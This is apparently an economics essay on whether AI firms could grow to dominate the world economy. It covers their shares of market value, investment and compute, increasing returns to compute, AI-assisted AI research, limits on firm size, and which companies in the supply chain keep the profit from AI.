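| Largest AI firms' share of listed companies' | Market value, end of 2025 | Investment, end of 2024 | Revenue, end of 2024 |
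|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30–40% | 26% | 12% |
| United States | 30–40% | 21% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 30–40% | – | – |
| Netherlands | 30–40% | 4% | 4% |
| China | about 10% | 1% | 2% |

In the United States and South Korea, these firms' share of investment was about twice their share of revenue, as one would expect of companies that build capacity ahead of sales. In the Netherlands, ASML had a high market value but accounted for only a small part of listed companies' sales.

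The table overstates the size of the AI business in one way, because it includes everything each company sells, such as Apple's phones and Tesla's cars. It also leaves out private companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so it understates China. The investment and revenue figures predate most of the growth of 2025 and 2026. China's share of market value is low partly because of politics. Frost and colleagues note that Chinese technology companies have lost a lot of value since 2020, after the government tightened its rules on competition and data.

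### Investment and imports

AI investment is already large enough to affect national growth figures. Frost and colleagues put AI-related investment at about 4.9% of US GDP in 2025, and at 3.5% in China and 2.5% in the euro area in 2024. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI. Epoch AI uses a narrower method for American data centres, counting construction, networking equipment, and only the computer spending that exceeds its 2015–2022 trend.

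These percentages do not mean that AI produced the same share of US output, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. To calculate GDP, statisticians add consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtract imports. If an American cloud company buys a $3 million rack of servers from a factory in Mexico, US investment rises by $3 million and so do US imports. US GDP does not change, and the production counts toward the GDP of Mexico and the countries that made the parts.

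Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, applied this correction to the first nine months of 2025. In the first quarter, investment in computers, software and related equipment seemed to add more than 1 percentage point to the annualised growth rate. Subtracting technology imports reduced that to about 0.3 points. The corrected figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, technology investment accounted for around 20% of US growth.

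Some economists had described AI as almost the only thing driving the American economy. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025. Furman's figure and the 20% can both be right, because American companies met much of their new demand with imports.

Investment is only part of the industry's output, however. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the technology industries' value added, which includes the services they sell. By this measure, technology contributed about 40% of US growth in the first half of 2025, though the figure includes a lot of ordinary computing.

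The services that data centres sell could soon matter as much as their construction. In one of their examples, a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building and cooling, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. If data centres stay full and rents stay that high, a new data centre's annual sales would be about as large as the cost of building it. Both conditions may fail, because a large increase in capacity would normally bring rents down.

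### How little of the compute the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together used 20 to 30%. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably below half.

The rest probably went to smaller developers, to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and to systems that generate images or choose which posts and advertisements people see. These estimates are tentative. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but perhaps only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million was running, because installation takes months.

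The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of the compute they used. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

The developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept outgrowing it by the same margin, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry could make chips and build data centres. Until then, part of their growth comes from outbidding other users. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first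 months of 2026, which suggests that this outbidding had already begun.

### The figures as shares of world output

World output will be about $126 trillion in 2026 if the IMF's projection is right.

| Figure | Amount | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.06% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, run rates, October 2026 | $131 billion | 0.10% |
| Nvidia, four times the quarterly profit reported in August 2026 | $240 billion | 0.19% |
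| Worldwide AI investment, yearly pace expected for 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, market value, 19 November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 1.4% |
| Nvidia, market value, 19 November 2026 | $3.6 trillion | 2.9% |

The market values are the largest figures in the table and the least relevant to current output. The investment figure, from Epoch AI, is the closest to a true share of output. Investment is final spending, so each chip is counted only once, and imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole. But this 0.8% goes to a very large number of firms, from chip designers to builders and electricians.

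Of the three companies in the table, Nvidia probably has the largest share of world output. Profit is part of value added, so Nvidia's share may be about 0.2%, or somewhat less if its profit included investment gains. If Anthropic's value added were 40% of its revenue, like Halden's, its share would be less than 0.03%.

None of these firms is close to dominating the world economy today, so the worry depends on how long their growth lasts. A group of firms that produces a thousandth of world output would produce half of it in about eight and a half years if it kept growing at the recent pace of 2.4-fold a year. If it tripled every year, it would take a little under seven years. At 50% a year, which would still be exceptional for companies of this size, it would take about 20.

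## Why AI firms might keep growing past the usual limits

Companies' growth normally slows as they get larger, because their markets fill up, rivals copy what they sell, and large organisations are hard to run. AI firms face the same pressures, but several features of their technology and workforce could weaken those pressures.

### Costly training and cheap copies

An AI developer spends a huge sum on training a general model, much less on adapting it to a particular purpose, and very little each time someone uses it (Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024).

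Suppose Halden, the invented developer, spends $10 billion to train a model and then $1 on computing for every task a customer gives it.

| Tasks sold | Training cost per task | Running cost per task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 10 billion | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 100 billion | $0.10 | $1 | $1.10 |

If Halden sells 10 billion tasks, a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has to charge more than five times as much to break even. Halden can also sell the same model to lawyers, programmers and travel agents, so they all help pay for one training run. Economists call this second advantage economies of scope.

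But the saving from spreading fixed costs shrinks as a firm grows. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tasks cuts Halden's average cost per task by $9, while going from 10 billion to 100 billion cuts it by only 90 cents. Fixed costs therefore explain well why small developers fail, but they are a weaker explanation of why one very large firm would keep outgrowing the others.

The number of developers that can survive depends on whether training costs rise faster than the market. If customers spend $100 billion a year and half of that is left after running costs, the market can support five developers that each spend $10 billion on training. If training costs then triple every year while the market only doubles, it can support three developers a year later and two the year after that. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for the leading models roughly tripled each year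 over about 15 years. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in 2025 and most of 2026, but has grown more slowly since August. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster in future.

Their own work shows how quickly the market can change. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier draft from April 2024, described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as far ahead of everyone else. By September, five companies had models so similar that users would prefer the best to the fifth-best only 57% of the time. One of the five, xAI, had reached the top three just 17 months after its founding. High fixed costs did not keep out newcomers with rich backers, but startups with less money did worse. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept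 and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising training costs were a major reason.

### Increasing returns to compute

Epoch AI makes the stronger argument that size keeps helping even after a firm has spread its training costs over many customers. A developer with twice as much compute can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, which gets more work out of each chip. Doing both more than doubles its output.

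The argument rests on two assumptions. Let I be the compute used for running a model and T the compute used for training it.

1. With a given model, output is proportional to I, because twice as many copies do twice as much work.
2. A developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. If it multiplies training compute by x, it can produce the same output with x^c times less running compute, where c is a constant.

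Together these imply that:

output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier research suggests c is around 1, though this is very uncertain. At that value, output would quadruple. If c were 0.5, output would rise about 2.8-fold.

Developers trade training costs against the cost of running a model. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which adds to the training cost but makes each later use cheaper. Or they can spend less on training, have a weaker model attempt each problem several times, and keep the best attempt.

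If the formula holds, one firm with all the chips produces twice as much as two equal firms combined that split them. A human workforce has no close equivalent to this advantage, because a company can't train one excellent engineer and then copy her.

The main weakness is that the formula measures output, while a firm's share of the economy depends on revenue. Epoch AI assumes stable prices but acknowledges that rising output could lower them. If Halden doubles its compute, produces four times as much and has to halve its price to sell it all, its revenue only doubles, so it no longer gets increasing returns. If the price falls by three-quarters, Halden's revenue stays the same while its computing bill doubles. This is a serious problem in practice because AI prices have been falling by far more than half each year. But part of that fall comes from better technology and competition, and would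 have happened even if no firm had expanded.

The trade between training and running compute is also limited, usually to a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Epoch AI shows that returns can keep increasing past this limit if a firm expands both kinds of compute together. But they cannot increase forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Beyond some point, more training no longer makes a model noticeably better at a given job.

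Until then, growth could accelerate. Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them, half for training and half for production. With c equal to 1 and Epoch AI's starting values, the growth rate of the chip stock rises by about 73% during the stock's first doubling, 53% during the second and 46% during the third. The increase per doubling then approaches about 41%. Epoch AI informally describes the growth rate as doubling each time, which overstates the increase. Growth is still superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. The example leaves out wear, shortages of materials and everything else that chip factories need, so it illustrates a tendency and doesn't predict how fast a real firm would grow.

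### From revenue to compute and back

A developer that earns more can buy more compute, use it to build better models, and earn more again. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on how much revenue rises when compute rises.

Suppose Halden has $100 billion in revenue and always spends the same share of its revenue on compute. An investor then pays for a one-off doubling of that compute. After that, Halden pays for compute from its own revenue again.

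| If doubling compute multiplies revenue by | Revenue after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | $174 billion | $156 billion | $143 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 2.30 | $230 billion | $271 billion | $331 billion |

In the top row, the benefit fades because the extra revenue is too small to pay for the extra compute. In the bottom row, Halden grows faster and faster without any more outside money. The boundary between these outcomes is where revenue exactly doubles, the same point at which increasing returns and falling prices cancel out in the previous example.

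Even a loop that fades can greatly amplify the effect of technical progress. If better algorithms and cheaper chips alone would raise Halden's revenue by 30% a year, and each round of the loop takes a year, a loop as strong as the one in the top row would turn that 30% growth into almost fourfold growth. A weaker loop, in which doubling compute multiplies revenue by only 1.41, would turn it into 69% growth.

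Nobody has measured these numbers reliably for a real developer. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its loop still depends on outside money, since the payments due under its contracts over twelve months equal 87% of its October run rate, not counting staff pay.

Revenue brings advantages besides chips. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of compute, so a rich developer can hire them more easily. Users provide data for further training, and many stick with the product they know. But Korinek and Vipra point out that user data is not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each additional batch helps much less than the one before.

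A rival can also pay for compute with money from another business, which I think is the strongest objection to the idea that this loop favours whoever is already ahead in AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is more than the combined October run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet can draw on its advertising income. So the loop could help several large companies outgrow the rest of the economy without any of them pulling ahead of the others.

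### AI that does AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which AI systems help build their successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Developers use their models to write code and run experiments, so the developer with the best internal model may build the next one sooner. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could keep pulling further ahead.

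In late 2026, Google gave conflicting accounts of how much AI was speeding up its AI research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. In the same week, *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said AI development at the company was speeding up and models had begun helping to build the next versions.

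In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, The News International reports, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret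 the results. AI can therefore help a lot without greatly speeding up research as a whole. The October report is also a more careful source than an interview about new products, though it describes an earlier point in a period of rapid change.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company with unusually good access, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

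Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help competitors. The evaluators add that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Measurements of the models themselves are mixed too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. Owen (2026) asks in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* whether AI can take over AI research entirely, and early results from a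 test called InnovationEval suggest it can't yet.

A firm's share of the economy depends less on the speed of progress than on how much that speed differs between firms. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and AI doubles the pace of research everywhere. The follower then needs only three months to reach the leader's present level. If AI instead makes the leader 2 times as fast and the follower 1.8 times, the lead grows every year by 2.4 months of progress, measured at the old pace. To keep widening its lead, the leader therefore needs better research tools than its rivals and has to keep them to itself. None of the 2026 evidence shows that any developer has had such an advantage for long.

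### Why human firms stop growing

Growth also makes a company harder to manage. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything from each other. He answered that using a market is costly. Buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate prices and write contracts, and a firm avoids some of this by telling its employees what to do. But managing people is costly too, so a firm stops expanding when organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it from somebody else.

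Much of the internal cost comes from conflicting interests. A salesperson on commission may promise features that the engineers can't build, and a division head may hide bad news to protect a budget. To prevent this, the company pays bonuses and hires supervisors and auditors, who have interests of their own.

Some of what a chief executive intends is lost at each layer of management, and the losses compound as a company adds layers. If every manager has ten subordinates, six layers are enough to direct a million workers. If each layer carries out 90% of what the one above it intended, only 53% of the chief executive's intention reaches the bottom. At 99% per layer, the share reaching the bottom would be 94%.

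Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, could remove most of these losses. In a company whose workers were all AIs that faithfully followed the chief executive's intentions, nobody would hide information, play office politics or need watching. Large size already has advantages in many industries, and Dai thinks rising coordination costs stop companies from exploiting them further. Without those costs, companies could become much bigger. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

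One advantage Dai mentions comes from mergers between monopolies. Suppose one monopolist spends $20 per customer to supply computing, and another uses that computing to sell an AI service. Nobody will pay more than $100 for the service, and every dollar off the price brings in one more customer. If each firm sets its own most profitable price, the supplier charges the AI company $60 per customer, and the AI company charges its customers $80. They get 20 customers and a combined profit of $1,200. A merged firm would charge $60, get 40 customers and make $1,600. Both the owners and the customers gain, so in this case a larger firm is more efficient.

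The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument quite compelling for human-level AI that reliably follows a person's intentions, but raised several objections. One was that shared goals do not give everyone the same information. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled more because their plans were too big and complicated to understand than because employees wanted different things. Shah also thought the argument fails if the economy runs on many AI services, each designed for a particular task, because those services could have conflicting interests. Finally, Shah expected existing institutions, especially antitrust law, to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and worried more about governments using AI in this way.

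Dai replied that copies with the same goals could ask each other for information and trust the answers. If a complete plan was too complicated to share, divisions could operate almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in when they could gain by cooperating. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were probably the larger problem. They still disagreed about politics. Dai thought that countries that allowed giant AI-run firms would outgrow the others, so antitrust rules might not last. Shah doubted that economic competition between countries works that way.

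In Coase's account, a firm's size depends on the cost of managing activities compared with the cost of buying them. This suggests another objection, because AI could lower both costs. AI agents could search thousands of suppliers, negotiate in seconds and check that the other side had kept its promises. Dai's essay begins with the possibility that different AGIs could coordinate much more easily than humans do. If separate companies' AIs could work together almost as well as one company's, the companies would have less reason to merge. Dai's argument therefore requires AI to reduce the cost of management by more than it reduces the cost of trade.

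### When decisions move to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give more precise conditions for when central control is advantageous. They start from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. They ask what happens if AI can collect and use that knowledge.

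Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. She therefore works harder if she expects a larger share of the resulting profit, which depends on who owns the café.

Two numbers matter most. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more her effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that she could get by running her own café without headquarters. Under the model's bargaining rule, her incentive differs between the two arrangements as follows, in units of what her effort is worth when she and headquarters operate her café alone:

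- If headquarters owns the cafés: λ/6
- If the managers own them: 1/6 + α/2

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certainly better if the managers' incentives are stronger too, which requires λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could get half the value on her own, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If she could get only a tenth, 1.3 would be enough. (Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, if the contribution of headquarters matters enough.)

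The result reverses if the manager's knowledge can't be passed on to anyone else. Headquarters then can't run the other café without her, so owning both brings it no gain from coordination when it bargains with her, and local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. AI changes the answer by turning such knowledge into data. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales records.

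Headquarters must also be able to process what it collects. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, λ has to exceed about 5.5 for central control to be worthwhile if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only about 1.1 if it can handle all 100. Greater processing capacity could therefore make central control worthwhile even if the gains from coordination stayed the same.

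AI might also make local managers more independent because, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge, headquarters' knowledge can become transferable too. If a café owner could get expert purchasing, accounting and marketing from an AI subscription, α might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, which would raise the threshold with two cafés from 1.3 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation where activities depend heavily on each other. But the model does not determine whether AI will raise λ or α more, and that could easily differ between industries.

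Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss other conditions that favour local decisions. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as a customer's tone of voice, and AI systems may lack data on rare cases. Local control is also better where a decision can't wait for a distant computer, or where conditions change unpredictably. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer one. They expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves.

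Historical evidence fits the view that AI could let firms grow past the usual limits, but it mostly concerns older technology. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell its shops when to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart's head office chose each store's stock using data sent by satellite. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Companies that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than number of employees. This doesn't prove that computers caused the concentration, since big chains also gained from cheap imports and bulk buying.

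### Unreliable workers and shared mistakes

A company of AIs also needs competent workers. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a model make every important decision for a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe some of the model's choices as comically bad. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of what they can do now, but it shows why loyalty is not enough. A worker that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it completes each step correctly 99.9% of the time.

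Adding more AI workers does not necessarily help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 studies in which groups of AI agents often did no better than a single good one, and sometimes did worse. They argue that this favours centralisation, since one strong agent could replace many weaker ones. But it also poses a problem for Dai's argument, because a company large enough to run much of the economy would need a huge number of agents working at once. If copies with the same goals still get in each other's way, then conflicting interests are only part of what limits a firm's size.

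Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Human employees have different training and habits, so one often notices what another has missed. Suppose an AI worker makes an error in 1% of its tasks. A checker with different weaknesses might miss a tenth of those errors, leaving one error per thousand tasks. A copy of the same model might miss 80% of them, leaving eight. The danger is greatest when every copy meets the same unusual situation, because a misjudgement that would lead to one bad loan at an ordinary company could lead to a million in an afternoon at a firm staffed by copies. Vipra and Korinek's draft lists homogenisation, or widespread reliance on the same few models, among the systemic risks that regulators should consider.

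A firm could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, or by training its own models differently for different jobs. But it would lose some of the benefit of identical workers that trust each other completely, and it might have to pay for audits and supervision again. How large an AI-run company grows may depend on how much supervision it still needs.

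## Which companies keep the profit from AI

A company can create something valuable and still make little money from it. In 2026, most of the profit from AI went to firms that supply AI developers, and analysts disagree about whether that will last.

### Creating value and keeping it

Suppose Halden's model does legal work worth $100 to a client, and the computing costs Halden $2. If nobody else offers anything similar, Halden can charge almost $100. But if a rival charges $3 for slightly worse work worth $95, the client gains $92 by using the rival, so Halden can charge at most $8. In general, a seller can charge its rival's price plus the extra value of its own product.

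Suppliers may take most of what is left. If chips are scarce and other developers want them too, the chips' owner can raise the rent enough to increase Halden's cost from $2 to $7. The client then keeps $92 of the value, the suppliers get $7 and Halden keeps $1, although its model is as useful as before.

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation companies usually keep, by comparing productivity growth with prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He found that most of the savings reached customers. If innovators had kept them, prices would have fallen much less than costs, and profits would have risen well above a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

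The benefit to society lasts much longer than the innovator's profit. If the innovator's share starts at a and shrinks at a yearly rate d, and future gains count for less at a discount rate r, then:

share of total value kept = a × r/(r + d)

With a at 7%, d at 20% and r at 9%, the innovator keeps 2.2% of the value, which was Nordhaus's overall estimate. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (2005), Nordhaus also made estimates for major industries and again concluded that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the value. He blamed the technology-share bubble of the 1990s on the "alchemist fallacy", in which an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to get rich at today's gold price, forgetting that gold will become cheap.

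Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century, and individual firms can keep a far larger share. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion. That would be 7% of the value AI creates only if AI created about $3.7 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. If AI creates less, either Nvidia is keeping an unusually large share, or its customers are paying now for benefits they expect later.

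### Where a customer's money goes

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a contract-drafting tool, and the application company that sells it pays $50 of that to an AI developer to use its model. The actual split would vary a lot between products.

If the developer resembles Anthropic, it then spends about $29 of the $50 on computing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based partly on the stock-market filing, puts compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion of the company's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the cloud company eventually spends half of the $29 on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would receive $14.50. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so it would keep nearly $11 and pass on less than $4 to TSMC, the memory makers and the firms that assemble servers. ASML would get a small part of that when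 TSMC bought new machines.

A company's operating margin is the share of revenue left after it has also paid for staff and research.

| Layer | Company and period | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | OpenAI, 2025 | −160% |
| AI developer | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | −3% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, 2025 | about 35% |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, quarter to July 2026 | 66% |
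| Chip manufacturer | TSMC, 2025 | about 50% |
| Equipment maker | ASML, 2025 | about 35% |

At the operating margin reported in Nvidia's results, Nvidia would make about $9.60 of operating profit from the law firm's $100. The developer would receive more than three times as much revenue as Nvidia but lose about $1.70.

The OpenAI figure is less certain because it comes from accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, and that it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, an amount larger than its total revenue.

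Cloud companies can also profit from selling other firms' models. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Amazon's cloud margin rose by 2.1 percentage points in one quarter, mainly because customers were buying Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon. Margins at other cloud companies had been flat or falling.

### Whether profit is moving to the developers

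The investment firm Apollo (2026) found that profit margins in AI rise with distance from the user, whereas in most industries the company that deals with the final customer has the higher margin. It puts the margin at 41% for upstream companies and −59% for models and applications. Apollo concludes that investors, not customers, are paying for the upstream profits, and that these profits will last only as long as the developers can keep raising money or increasing their revenue.

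The −59% is an equally weighted average of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. If Apollo's figures are operating margins, OpenAI's must have been worse than −100%, so the average describes neither company well. Anthropic also fits Apollo's account less well than OpenAI does. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, before paying for long-term investments.

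SemiAnalysis had reached nearly the opposite conclusion on 1 May, when Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) wrote in *AI Value Capture* that AI labs had gone from capturing almost none of the value a year earlier to capturing all of it. Infrastructure firms had made the money from 2023 to 2025, but then AI agents became good enough to do hours of office work for a few dollars. Newer chips and better software also made each answer much cheaper to produce. According to Nishball and colleagues, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within months.

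Both sets of figures could describe the same company. A developer with $100 of revenue that spends $30 on serving customers has a gross margin of 70%. If it also spends $129 on training, research, staff and everything else, its operating margin is −59%. The gross margin is the better guide if the developer could stop training new models and keep selling the old ones. If its customers would leave as soon as a rival released something better, training is a cost of staying in business, and the operating margin is the better guide.

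Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin also differ. PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter. By Sacra's figures, the company spent 48% of its revenue that quarter on compute and infrastructure, including training, which leaves 52%. PitchBook's estimate therefore looks low, unless Anthropic had other large direct costs, such as commissions to cloud platforms. The 70% margin is possible if more than a third of that compute and infrastructure spending was for training and research.

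SemiAnalysis also forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. According to the economist Brad DeLong, the forecast relied on fast revenue growth, higher gross margins and costs that grew much more slowly than revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss, but without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion, close to the forecast. The assumption about costs was still wrong, because spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

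The main reason was $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, about half of Anthropic's computing bill. So in the first full quarter after SemiAnalysis published its claim, some of the profit moved back to suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin stayed at about 75% while its revenue grew 20% in a quarter. However, Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71 or 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

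Nishball and colleagues think suppliers could take much more of the profit from AI. They calculated that a cloud company renting out Nvidia's new Rubin chips needed about $4.92 per chip-hour to earn a normal return, while customers training models might pay up to $12.25 before older chips became a better deal. Nvidia could have raised its server prices by about 40% and still left room for everyone else to profit. They suggest that it kept prices lower to avoid antitrust trouble and to keep customers from switching to other chips. TSMC has also traditionally charged less than it could during shortages. If this is right, part of the developers' margin depends on how long their suppliers choose to charge less than they could.

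### Competition between developers

The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, thinks competition will limit everyone's profits. In his view, stories in which the owners of AI companies end up with all the money leave out this competition. If data centres or models earn unusually high profits, other firms build more of them and cut prices to win customers, and building a lot of capital lowers the return on it.

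Smith also argued that investors agreed with him. In August 2025, the large listed AI companies had high but not extreme share prices relative to their earnings, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion. That evidence is out of date, since Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Investors now expect larger profits than they did then, though they may be repeating the alchemist's mistake.

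Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* applied the same argument to AI agents in May 2026. It accepted that companies would pay a great deal to keep access to the best models, but argued that the price could be lower than what they were willing to pay. It predicted that most of the new value would go to users because the leading models were close in ability. Developers might still make a profit, but competition could squeeze their margins even as sales grew enormously.

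SemiAnalysis replies that the best model's lead is still large enough to matter. Nishball and colleagues say their firm was spending on Claude at an annual rate of up to $10.95 million and would have paid much more for a faster version of the best model. They also argue that a price war makes little sense while computing power is scarce, because a developer whose chips are fully busy can't serve the customers it would win by cutting prices. On this view, several developers could earn high profits at the same time until enough new data centres opened.

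Anthropic's prices suggest that customers and developers each keep some of the gains from better AI. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $75 per million output tokens for its Opus model. By November 2025 the new version cost $5 and $25, and Sacra now lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Customers have received a large part of the gains at that level of capability. But Anthropic has also introduced Fable, a more capable model that costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. A developer can keep its average price up this way only while it keeps producing clearly better models.

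Customers might also stay with a developer because switching takes work. A bank that moves to another developer may have to rewrite instructions, repeat security checks and retrain staff. So far, though, business customers seem to switch fairly readily. Sacra reports that many use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after new releases. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

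Anthropic's contracts also suggest that its customers have more freedom to change their spending than it does. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than three months of sales. Anthropic's own commitments, mostly to computing suppliers, were about 65 times as large. If a competitor released a better model, customers could leave much sooner than Anthropic could cut its costs.

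Competition had not yet reduced profits across the American economy by early 2026. Axios' *Why U.S. corporate profits are surging* reports that domestic companies' profits were 12.2% of gross domestic income in the first quarter, the highest share since the early 1950s. Smith's argument is about what happens after firms have had time to build more capacity, so one boom year is weak evidence against it.

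### Open-weight models as a test

Open-weight models put the most direct pressure on developers' prices. Many companies can host the same model, so they compete with each other and can't charge much above cost.

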